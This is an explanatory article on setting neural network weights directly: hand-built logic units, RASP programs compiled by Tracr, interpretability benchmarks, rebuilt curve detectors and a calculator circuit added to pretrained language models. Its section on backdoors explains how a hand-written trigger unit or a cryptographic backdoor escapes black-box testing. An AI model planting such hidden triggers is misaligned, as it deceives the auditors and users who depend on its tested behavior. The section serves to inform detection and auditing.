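# Writing neural network weights by hand to specify or constrain AI behavior

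## What it means to write a network's weights directly

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it computes. A network that flags spam and one that flags forged invoices may share the same layout and differ only in their weights. The weights almost always come from training. Engineers supply examples, a program measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, and an algorithm called gradient descent changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the network does its job, although nobody chose any individual weight.

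In direct construction, somebody instead works out which weights would produce a chosen behavior and sets them to those values, without gradient descent. The weights can be calculated by hand, generated by a compiler or, since 2026, worked out by a large language model.

Writing weights directly raises two questions for AI safety. The first is whether it can give a network properties that training cannot, since a network's good behavior on its training examples doesn't prove that it will behave well elsewhere. The second is what we can learn from the technique about hidden behavior that someone else has put in a network, since anyone who can write a wanted behavior into weights can also write an unwanted one.

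### Units, layers and transformers

The smallest part of a network is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the one-input example max(0, 2x + 1). Here 2 is the weight, 1 is the bias, and the activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive totals unchanged. Biases count as weights for most purposes, since training adjusts both.

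Units that share the same inputs form a layer, and in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the activation function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single round of multiplying and adding. The universal approximation theorem shows that an MLP with suitable activation functions and weights can approximate any continuous function, but it doesn't provide a method for finding those weights.

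Gradient descent searches for weights that reduce the error E on a set of examples. Each step changes every weight w to w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size and ∂E/∂w measures how fast the error would rise if w rose. E measures error only on those examples, so training doesn't directly specify how the network behaves on inputs unlike them. Trained weights also look different from written ones. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, Alan Turing Institute, 2026) examines a network for the arcade game Breakout whose weights OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra wrote number by number. Only 4% of its weights are nonzero, and these have a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. In a conventionally trained network, nearly every weight is nonzero, the median size is 0.08 and none reaches 9.

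Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the residual stream. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers* uses the dimensions of GPT-3, an early large model, which has 12,288 numbers per token and 96 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so whatever earlier layers put there remains unless a later one cancels it.

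Each layer consists of attention heads followed by an MLP layer. Attention heads are the only components that move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for that token and every earlier one, scores each key against the query, and converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1. It mixes information from those tokens in these proportions and adds the result to the current token's vector. The MLP layer processes each token's vector separately. Each of its neurons computes one weighted sum of the vector's entries, applies an activation function, and adds a multiple of a fixed output vector to the token's vector.

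Before each part, most transformers also normalize the vector, rescaling it to a standard size. Made of Bugs omits this step because it matters little for understanding the design, but it is a considerable nuisance for someone setting weights by hand.

### One unit that computes AND

A unit with two inputs, weights 1 and 1, and bias −1.5 outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). Suppose an input of 1 means "true", an input of 0 means "false", and any output above 0 counts as "on".

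| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The unit is on exactly when both inputs are true, which is logical AND. Two binary inputs allow only these four cases, so the table proves that the unit computes AND for every possible input.

If both inputs are 0.7, the total is −0.1 and the unit outputs 0, although most people would round both inputs up to "true". If both are 0.8, the total is 0.1 and the output is a fifth of its usual value. The table is still correct, but it doesn't cover these inputs.

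The proof extends to inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. If each input is within e of 0 or 1, the total is at most 2e − 0.5 when one input is true and at least 0.5 − 2e when two are. The unit therefore gives the right answer whenever e is below 0.25. This limit allows an input of 0.8 in place of 1, but not 0.7.

Input errors within the limit can still affect later units. Doubling the unit's output makes a clean "true" equal to 1, ready for another AND unit, but inputs of 0.8 and 0.8 then yield 0.2, which is too little to switch the next unit on. Changing the bias moves the problem to other inputs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which gives exactly 1 for two true inputs. However, inputs of 1 and 0.2 now produce 0.2, whereas they produced 0 with the bias of −1.5.

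One remedy is to clean the inputs first. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a repair in two ReLU steps: compute y = ReLU(x − 1/4), then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). This maps inputs up to 0.25 to exactly 0, inputs from 0.75 upward to exactly 1, and inputs in between to values between 0 and 1 (0.5 stays at 0.5). The paper describes a slightly stronger effect, with everything below one half going to 0 and everything else to 1. A finite ReLU network can narrow the range of intermediate inputs but not eliminate it, because its output is continuous. Still, the repair turns 0.8 into 1 and 0.7 into 0.9, and the AND unit then works on both pairs.

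Clean inputs are rare inside a trained network. Trained networks seem to represent more features than their vectors have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. Because of the overlap, measuring one feature also picks up traces of others. Hänni and colleagues therefore require that every feature be measurable to within a fixed error ε on every input. A weaker condition, that some threshold separates "present" from "absent", is not enough because the gap may be too narrow for any MLP layer to compute a usable AND of two features.

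Normalization causes a different problem, because it multiplies the inputs by a factor that depends on the rest of the vector while the bias stays fixed. If the factor is 2, a single true input gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, the output that two true inputs should give. If the factor is one half, two true inputs give −0.5, so the unit never turns on. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) reports that this factor varies more than 250-fold in pretrained language models.

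### Three kinds of direct construction

How much of this trouble arises depends on how much of the network the builder controls, and someone who builds a network from nothing controls all of it. The blog post *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* sets every weight of a small transformer that continues the sequence "aabaab…". Each token has a vector of eight numbers: five mark its position, two show whether it is an "a" or a "b", and one is scratch space. The attention head averages the current token and the one before, counting "a" as +1 and "b" as −1. The average is 1 after "aa" and 0 after a mixed pair, and the final weights turn 1 into the prediction "b" and 0 into "a". Normalization had been turning ones and zeros into 1.732 and −0.577, so the design leaves it out, which is possible because a builder who starts from nothing can delete whatever gets in the way. Tracr, a compiler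 that turns short programs into transformer weights, also builds whole networks from nothing, as Astra did with its Breakout network.

A second kind adds a hand-written component to a trained network. Sah added circuits for exact arithmetic to two open language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, by widening the residual stream and reserving the new space for those circuits. The builder knows every weight in the new part but must work with the trained part as it is, including its normalization, and avoid damaging its existing abilities.

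The third kind changes weights that training has already set. Model editing methods, for example, find where a language model stores a fact and change the weights there. In another example, from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had Astra change 0.016% of the weights of a small Qwen model to stop it from getting stuck in loops. An edit needs no new components, but the existing weights may serve purposes that nobody has mapped, so a change that is correct for one input can be harmful for another.

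The distinction between writing weights directly and training them is sometimes unclear. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes the "fast weight programmers" of the early 1990s, in which one network outputs the weights of a second. The first network was trained by gradient descent, so the second network's weights come indirectly from training. Other researchers compile a module exactly and then use training to connect it to a language model. The module's exactness does not guarantee that the trained connection is exact.

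### Specification, guarantee and test score

A specification is an exact statement of what a network must or must not do, and on which inputs. Albarghouthi writes specifications in the form "for any input that meets this condition, the network produces an output that meets that one". The specification for the AND unit would be that, for any two inputs that each lie within 0.2 of 0 or 1, the output is above 0 exactly when both inputs are near 1. A guarantee is a proof that the specification holds for every input in the stated set, and the algebra above is such a proof for the AND unit.

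A test score measures how often the network was right on a sample. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) distinguishes verification from testing by requiring provable results. The strongest result is either a proof that the network has the required property or a counterexample. Weaker results prove bounds on the network's behavior. Where a full mathematical proof is out of reach, the survey also accepts a statistical guarantee, which limits the likely error.

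A test occasionally amounts to a proof because it covers every relevant input. The handmade "aab" transformer made all 27 test predictions correctly. It takes in at most the last five tokens, so the 27 test contexts reduce to six different inputs, which are all the inputs the sequence can produce from its second token on. The design doesn't specify what the network should do outside the sequence. Given "bbbbb", it continues with "aabaab", which looks like a sensible recovery, but the design notes had set the pair "bb" aside as an error case, so this behavior was an unplanned result of the arithmetic.

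People lack a specification for most of what they want from AI. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a cat, as Albarghouthi points out, so people train networks to do it. The lack of a specification also makes it hard to write the weights directly. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits, its networks averaged 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained network with the same layout.

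A specification can still cover only part of a network's behavior. For example, it can require a collision-avoidance network to turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left, without defining good flying. It must also state which inputs it covers, which is difficult for camera images. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) does this by describing the relevant states of the world and the process that turns each state into an input, then proves an error bound for every input that can arise this way. The network in that work was trained, so a guarantee does not require writing the weights directly. Directly written weights still need a stated property and a proof, although a known design makes the proof easier.

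### Backdoors and who can find them

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. With small changes, the AND unit can act as one. If the trigger is a pattern of thirty binary inputs, k of them ones, the unit needs a weight of 1 wherever the pattern has a one, −1 wherever it has a zero, and a bias of 0.5 − k. The exact pattern produces 0.5, and each wrong bit lowers the total by 1, so the unit activates only on the trigger. A large outgoing weight lets it override the rest of the network. A random input matches the pattern about once in a billion tries, so a million random tests would miss it more than 99.9% of the time.

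*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy test on held-back applications, but the firm keeps a secret key that shows how to alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. Such altered applications almost never occur by chance, so the backdoor doesn't affect the test score. The firm uses the key to compute a new alteration for each applicant instead of reusing a fixed trigger pattern.

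An attacker can plant a backdoor without editing the weights directly, by poisoning the training data. The attacker adds altered examples to the training set, and gradient descent then produces weights that respond to the trigger. Writing the weights directly gives the attacker finer control but requires access to the network itself.

Access also affects what a defender can find. With black-box access, a defender can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, a defender can also inspect the weights and internal values. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) include the freedom to retrain the model in white-box access. They consider black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors because there are too many possible inputs to try.

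A white-box inspection would soon reveal the thirty-input unit, because its input weights are all equal and its connection to the output is unusually large. Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that are harder to find. They use a digital signature scheme to build one that no efficient black-box search can expose. For certain simple kinds of network, they also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored version from one without a backdoor, even given all the weights and the training data.

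## Programs compiled into small transformers

Setting every weight by hand is manageable for a network that continues "aabaab…" but tedious for almost anything larger. A compiler can instead calculate the weights that make a transformer carry out a short, human-readable program. The resulting networks are mainly used in interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks do what they do. Researchers know in advance how a compiled network works because someone wrote the program it carries out. Nobody uses these networks as products, since running the same programs directly on an ordinary computer takes far less computation.

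### RASP, a language that fits a transformer

Ordinary programming languages suit transformers badly because a loop in a language like Python can run for as long as its input requires, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), which contains only operations a transformer can perform.

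Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per input token. The language provides `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. For the input "a x b x", `tokens` is [a, x, b, x] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3]. Programs build other sequences from these two.

Elementwise operations treat each position separately. On the same input, `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3, 4], and `tokens == "x"` gives [false, true, false, true]. In a transformer, an MLP layer computes these operations.

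A program combines values from different positions by using `select` and then `aggregate`. The `select` operation takes two sequences and a condition and marks, for each position, the positions that satisfy the condition. For example, `select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The `aggregate` operation then averages another sequence over the marked positions. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and a position has all three marked, it receives 20. If only one is marked, it receives that value unchanged, so the two operations can also move tokens. A program can reverse a sequence by marking, for each position, the one equally far from the other end.

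This closely matches what an attention head does. The marks correspond to the scores between queries and keys, and the averaging corresponds to mixing information in the proportions those scores determine. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the marked positions, which is enough to build a histogram or find where each number belongs in a sorted list.

RASP has no loops that depend on the input, and whether one position selects another can depend only on those two positions. Because of these limits, a finished program shows how large a transformer the task needs. Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether two kinds of brackets balance independently of each other. It needs two layers and three heads, the same as a transformer that other researchers had designed by hand for the task. Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers of the sizes their programs implied. One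 of these, trained to match the program's attention patterns as well as its answers, reached 99.9% accuracy on a counting task.

RASP covers only tasks that a person can program. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model or a translation system in it, because nobody can write one in any other programming language.

### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It first converts the program into a graph with one node per operation and works out every value each variable could take. These values are finite in number because the user fixes the vocabulary and maximum input length beforehand. Tracr then translates each node separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and each `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention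 head. Finally, it assigns these parts to layers and fills in the weight matrices.

Tracr stores each variable in its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, for the entire depth of the network. Some variables use one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 elsewhere. For these, an MLP block can act as a lookup table. Others are numbers stored in a single dimension, and MLP blocks approximate functions of them with straight-line segments. Because the subspaces don't overlap, the variables don't interfere with each other as they would in superposition.

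The main worked example in Tracr computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In slightly simplified RASP it reads:

```
is_x       = indicator(tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: the token, its position, and a constant 1 that the layers can use to make biases. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which both start at 0.

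Tracr's networks alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. The program's first step doesn't need attention, so the first attention layer writes nothing. The first MLP layer writes `is_x`, which requires only one neuron that reads the "token is x" dimension and adds the same value to the `is_x` dimension. The head in the second attention layer does the averaging and writes `frac_prevs`. The second MLP layer writes nothing and is there only because an MLP layer must follow each attention layer. The two working layers produce the following on "a x b x".

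| Position | Token | First MLP layer writes `is_x` | Values the head averages | Second attention layer writes `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | x | 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | b | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

At position 2, for instance, the head gives a weight of one third to each of the first three positions and so adds 1/3 to the vector for "b". The network also places a marker token before every input. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when a program selects no positions, the head can put all its weight on the marker, whose value is 0.

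For a program this small, one could confirm the result by running every input, since four possible tokens and at most four positions allow only 340. For larger programs, the guarantee depends on the compiler being correct. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) reports that Tracr rejects some valid programs with an error and incorrectly compiles certain programs that average over several positions. Tracr includes a validator to catch incorrect compilations. People who build datasets with Tracr also run each compiled network on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the program's, but this doesn't prove that the two match on every input.

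Tracr could compile a solution to every task in the original RASP work, although Lindner and colleagues had to rewrite some of the programs. Tracr doesn't let a program join two selections with "and" or "or", for example. It also assigns parts to layers by rules of thumb, so its networks often have more layers than they need, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

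### Compressing a compiled network

Trained networks don't reserve a dimension for each variable. Gradient descent doesn't favor that arrangement, because rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match gives a network that computes exactly the same thing with every variable spread over many dimensions. With superposition, the variables also overlap.

Lindner and colleagues used compiled networks to watch this overlap develop. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained one new matrix, W, which compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Each layer writes its output through W and reads its input through the transpose of W. The training loss adds the error in the final output to the squared difference between the compressed and original networks' outputs at every layer, so it strongly penalizes departures from the original computation.

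The "fraction of x" network could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but it got worse below 6. In the W that gradient descent learned at 8 dimensions, the three variables that the answer depends on ("token is x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had dimensions to themselves. Gradient descent had dropped the dimensions for the tokens a, b and c, which the program never uses. The position variables overlapped in the remaining space, which does little harm because only one of them is active for a given token. Earlier work on superposition in very small networks had found the same pattern of dropping useless features and overlapping rarely active ones. Lindner and colleagues also found that `is_x` and "token is x" shared part of their space, which those earlier networks could not have shown. The two variables apparently overlap because they carry nearly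 the same information at different stages of the computation.

For a sorting program, the compressed network matched the compiled one less closely. It sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled network (1 would mean that they pointed in identical directions). The difference came from the variable that holds each token's target position. Tracr had given it one dimension per possible position, while the compressed network stored it as a number in a single dimension. Gradient descent could adjust only one matrix, and the loss penalized differences from the compiled network at every layer, but training still changed the method enough that the program no longer described the network exactly.

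### Testing interpretability methods on compiled networks

Many interpretability methods produce a circuit, meaning a claim about which attention heads and MLP layers carry out a task. Researchers have no independent way to check that claim for an ordinary trained network, but for a compiled network they can compare the claim with the program it was compiled from.

That requires many programs, and RASP is awkward to write. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) asked language models to write them. With 20 worked examples in its prompt and five attempts per task, GPT-4-turbo got 57 of 101 programs right (56%), mostly the easy ones, compared with 96% when it wrote the same algorithms in Python. This result is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-6 Astra has since written a Breakout network's weights directly. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs themselves and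 released 121, each with its compiled transformer. Most use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, the longest uses 43, and the largest transformers have 2.7 million weights.

They recommend using the collection to test interpretability methods but not to develop them. A method that can explain trained networks should also be able to explain these much simpler ones, so failing on them is informative. Passing is less informative because the method may depend on the unusual sparsity of compiled weights. Lindner and colleagues also call such tests a minimum bar.

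In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) list what makes Tracr's networks unrealistic: most weights and internal values are zero, no features are in superposition, and a task uses only a small part of the available space. To fix this, they train a new, ordinary-looking transformer to have the same circuit as the compiled one. They match each head and MLP layer in the compiled network to a counterpart in the new network, then train with swaps. In a swap, the network runs on one input while one of its components gives the output it would have given for a different input. Suppose the "fraction of x" network runs on "a x b x", but its `is_x` component behaves as if the input were "x x b x". The compiled network then outputs 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, and training pushes the new network to give the same outputs when the same swap is made in its matching component.

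Swaps of this kind were already used in training, but a component without a counterpart in the program could still influence the output even when the measured match was perfect. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped these components and penalized any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. The full set has 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs.

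Tests of five circuit-finding methods on these networks settled a comparison that earlier work had left unclear. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, did better than a method that learns which components to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). A much faster method, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance, did poorly in its basic form, but a refined version came close to ACDC.

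A Tracr network has its circuit by construction. Retraining makes the network more realistic, but the evidence that it has the circuit then comes only from tests. Gupta and colleagues note that the extra penalty keeps unassigned components from affecting the output on inputs like those used in training, but not necessarily on others. Retraining also often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same procedure to 30 more RASP programs, and 21 of the resulting transformers did not reproduce their program's behavior on new inputs. One other program took too long to compile, which left eight usable networks.

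*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends the collection with descriptions of what 163 components in 84 circuits are for, so that an AI agent's explanation of a component can be graded against the correct one.

Thurnherr and Riesen trained a transformer to reverse the compilation, reading a network's weights and writing out the program. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them to make the training data. The transformer is based on a speech-recognition model, but takes weights as input instead of sound, with each weight matrix as one token. On 1,000 new networks, its program matched the original exactly 26% of the time and was functionally equivalent 73% of the time. One equivalent program replaced negative numbers with zero where the original took absolute values, which makes no difference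 for a variable that is never negative.

A tool that recovers a program from a network's weights would be very useful for detecting hidden behavior, and Thurnherr and Riesen suggest training a narrower version to look only for signs such as backdoors. Their decompiler is still far from such a tool. It has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it decompiles and was trained only on Tracr's sparse weights, and even a correct 12-line RASP program can take a person minutes to understand.

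*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts short RASP-like programs from small transformers that learned algorithmic tasks by gradient descent. The method often works on transformers that can also handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. So at least some trained networks contain programs of the kind that Tracr compiles. However, these are small models trained on formal problems, and nothing comparable exists for a full language model.

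### Rebuilding curve detectors by hand

One can also test an explanation of a trained network by writing weights based on it and checking whether they do the same job. The best-known attempt concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier with ten neurons in an early layer that each respond to curves at a different orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied the weights leading up to these neurons, worked out the algorithm those weights implement, and built a replacement from scratch.

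The replacement has hundreds of neurons across five layers and roughly 50,000 weights. A short Python program set the weights, and its author copied no values from the original. The first layers contain filters for fine stripes at particular angles. Later layers combine these into short line fragments, then lines and rough curves, and finally curves. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from neurons that detect simpler shapes along the outline of its own shape. This is manageable because the network contains many rotated copies of the same few designs, so someone who understands one curve detector can produce the other nine by rotating it.

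The hand-set neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did to artificial images of curves with various radii and orientations, but they were less robust to color and texture. This match on drawn curves is a weaker result than restoring the classifier's accuracy on photographs, where color and texture are common.

Even so, rebuilding is a harder test than most, because a set of weights determines a response to every image. Someone can call a neuron a "curve detector" after looking at a few images that activate it, without knowing how it works or what any of its weights should be. The rebuilt neurons' failures also show what the explanation left out, in this case the handling of color and texture. Lindner and colleagues propose a similar test with compiled components, in which researchers would replace parts of a trained model with them one by one and use the result to measure how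 well people understand the model.

But a successful rebuild doesn't show that the explanation divides the network into the right parts. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for features spread over several neurons and found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps between the orientations of the known ones. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the neurons and Gorton's features as parts of one continuous representation of a curve's orientation. On that view, the ten neurons do detect curves as *Curve Circuits* describes, but the variable the network represents is an angle, and the rebuilt circuit reproduces ten samples of it.

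### Adding ten-digit numbers with fewer than 100 weights

A transformer can implement a simple algorithm with very few weights. In 2026 a post circulated about AI coding agents that had trained a transformer with fewer than 1,000 weights to add two ten-digit numbers. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a transformer built by hand in response, with 95 nonzero weights.

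People add from the right and carry as they go, which is awkward for a transformer that outputs its answer from the left. The hand-built network avoids carrying by storing the whole sum as one number and outputting its digits starting with the most significant.

The transformer gets the place values from ALiBi, a standard way of encoding position that lowers an attention score in proportion to distance. Scores pass through an exponential before they become attention weights, so a steady drop in score shrinks the weight by the same factor at every step. With a factor of ten, the weights are powers of ten. The plus and equals signs restart the sequence for the next number. Because each number in the input is padded with zeros to a fixed length, the builder can calculate in advance how much to scale each restart.

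The network then has to add up each digit times its place value, but an attention head can only average. The builder therefore has the network compute 1/N, where N is the number of tokens so far, by averaging a 1 at the first token with zeros at every other token. The network multiplies the candidate digits by 1/N before comparing them with the average, so N cancels out. (The version of attention used here divides by N + 1, which also cancels.) Digits already written after the equals sign count as negative, so the total is always the amount that remains to be written.

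The network chooses the next digit by finding which candidate digit plus one half is nearest to the remaining amount. If 374 remains and the next place is hundreds, the amount is 3.74 hundreds. The nearest of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on is 3.5, so the next digit is 3 and 74 remains. Two ReLU units can measure each distance, because ReLU(e) + ReLU(−e) is the absolute value of e. Ties can occur only when nothing but zeros would follow, which is always true at the last digit of a sum. For example, an amount of exactly 3 is as far from 2.5 as from 3.5, and the network has to choose 3.5.

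The number of weights depends on what one counts. The figure of 95 excludes zeros. Excluding identity matrices as well lowers it to 36, and reusing part of the input embedding lowers it to 28. A second method of encoding position would lower it to about 22, and not counting embeddings would lower it to about 12. None of these totals includes the ALiBi slope, which the builder concedes should arguably count. All of them are far below the agents' limit of a thousand weights.

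The network gives exact results only if the computer stores its numbers precisely enough. A single activation holds the sum, which can have 11 digits, but the common 32-bit format is accurate to only about 7. The builder therefore used 64-bit numbers, which almost nobody uses for training. The design also multiplies its final scores by a large factor, which would probably make training unstable. For these reasons, the builder doubts that gradient descent could find this solution. The builder also says they cannot hand-code a network that writes poetry.

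Tracr's networks are also easier to compile to than ordinary transformers because they leave out normalization. But in *The Art of Transformer Programming*, Leviathan (2022) set weights by hand for sorting, searching, table lookup and decimal addition on a standard decoder with normalization. Much of the effort went into counteracting parts of the transformer that exist to help gradient descent, such as normalization. Normalization does no harm if the builder pads each vector so that its mean and spread are always the same, because it then multiplies everything by a constant that the builder can allow for. Padding takes up dimensions, and Leviathan found that many of the complications disappear once the transformer is large enough.

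## A calculator built into a pretrained language model

Small language models often get multi-digit arithmetic wrong, so deployed systems usually let the model call an external calculator. Sah instead built a calculator circuit into the weights of Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. The circuit adds, subtracts and multiplies integers of up to six digits. For multiplication, the two numbers can have at most seven digits in total. When the text reaches the equals sign, the circuit computes the answer and raises the output scores of the correct digits. It then switches off, and the language model continues the text.

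The builder needs to know very little about the model in advance. Sah measured the typical size of the vectors at each normalization step, a total of 81 numbers for Granite. Estimating these sizes from the weights, without running any text through the model, worked almost as well.

### Why one layer can't form a threshold

A fixed bias fails under normalization, so a builder can replace it with a reference signal that always equals 1 before normalization. (Granite and Qwen also have no biases in their MLP layers.) Normalization multiplies the reference and the inputs by the same factor, λ. The total for the AND unit becomes λ(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), which has the correct sign for every λ. Its size still depends on λ, but later layers need a clean 0 or 1.

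Each MLP neuron in these models computes two weighted sums. It applies an activation function called SiLU to one of them, the gate, and multiplies the result by the other. SiLU(s) equals s times a number between 0 and 1, so its absolute value is never larger than that of s. If the two sums are a and b when λ is 1, they are λa and λb for any other λ, so the neuron's output has absolute value at most λ²|ab|. This output shrinks toward 0 as λ does, but a threshold has to output 1 for every input above the limit, however small λ is. A single layer of such neurons therefore can't form a threshold that is independent of λ.

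If λ stays within a known range, the argument shows only that the weights must be very large, in proportion to 1/λ² at the smallest λ. But λ varies more than 250-fold in these models, so λ² varies more than 62,500-fold.

### Canceling the factor with a row of neurons

Dividing a signal by the reference cancels λ, so the circuit needs a way to divide. Sah divides using a row of neurons whose input weights grow by a factor of about 1.73 from one neuron to the next. A neuron with weight −α on both the reference and the signal x outputs SiLU(−αλ) × (−αλx). Writing t for αλ, this equals x · t²/(1 + eᵗ). The factor t²/(1 + eᵗ) is close to 0 when t is very small or very large, and peaks at about 0.48. When λ is 1, the neurons in the middle of the row contribute the following multiples of x.

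| t | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 5.21 | 9.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t²/(1 + eᵗ) | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.269 | 0.451 | 0.426 | 0.148 | 0.010 |

If λ rises by a factor of 1.73, every neuron moves one column to the right and contributes what its neighbor contributed before. The total stays the same, provided the row extends far enough at both ends. Including the neurons outside the table, the total is about 1.495 times x, so an outgoing weight of about 0.669 gives x. Between these steps of λ, the result changes by less than seven parts in a million.

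A threshold takes two layers. A neuron in the first layer subtracts the limit (a multiple of the reference) from the signal to get s, and computes SiLU(s) × s. The result is a positive number of unknown size if the signal is well above the limit, and almost 0 if it is well below. The second layer uses the row of neurons to divide this result by itself, which turns the positive number into 1 and leaves the tiny one near 0. Signals very close to the limit can give a value between 0 and 1. This problem doesn't occur when the signal represents a whole number and the limit lies halfway between two whole numbers.

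When Sah replaced the row with a single neuron tuned to the typical λ, arithmetic accuracy fell from 96.7% to 8.3% in Granite and from 99.7% to 20.0% in Qwen.

Every token has its own λ, so a number copied from one token to another arrives with the wrong factor. The circuit therefore copies the reference along with the number and divides at the destination. In Granite, attention heads do the copying. Most of Qwen's layers use a recurrent mechanism called Gated DeltaNet instead of attention, and the Qwen circuit uses only those layers. Sah set the weights in these layers so that the added part carries no memory from one token to the next, since leftover values would corrupt the result.

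### Extra width, mostly filled with zeros

The circuit also needs somewhere to store its signals. A trained model uses every direction of its residual stream to some extent, so clearing space damages it. When Sah cleared the least-used directions in Granite, the circuit still got 97.5% of problems right, but the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 14.3 to 1,743. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

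Sah instead widened the residual stream from 2,560 numbers per token to 3,700 in Granite and 5,115 in Qwen. Every weight that would connect the old entries to the new ones is zero, so the language model and the circuit affect each other only through normalization until both contribute to the output scores.

Normalization divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. Adding K entries close to zero to the d existing ones hardly changes the sum of the squares, but the average is now taken over d + K entries. Without a correction, the language signals would come out too large by a factor of √((d + K)/d). Sah therefore multiplies the normalization weights of the language part by √(d/(d + K)). For Qwen, d is 2,560 and K is 2,555, so the correction factor is about 0.71. Omitting it cut accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, from 92.7% to 38.5% in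 Qwen and from 76.7% to 57.5% in Granite.

The correction is perfect only when the new entries are empty. The signals the circuit stores in them slightly shrink the language signals, so Sah starts the circuit's signals at a small scale, 1/16 in Granite and 1/512 in Qwen.

The circuit has 1.33 million nonzero weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen, less than 0.06% of each model's total. But the wider Qwen has 10.2 billion weights instead of 4.2 billion when stored as ordinary matrices, and nearly all the added weights are zeros. Sah wrote software that skips the zeros, which reduces the memory needed from 19.1 to 10.7 GiB, compared with 7.9 GiB for unmodified Qwen.

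### Accuracy, and the model around the circuit

Sah tested both models on 1,200 new problems with numbers of one to six digits. The models ran in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models.

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model: correct answer | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| With circuit: digits from the circuit correct | 99.17% | 100% |
| With circuit: complete answer correct | 97.08% | 99.50% |

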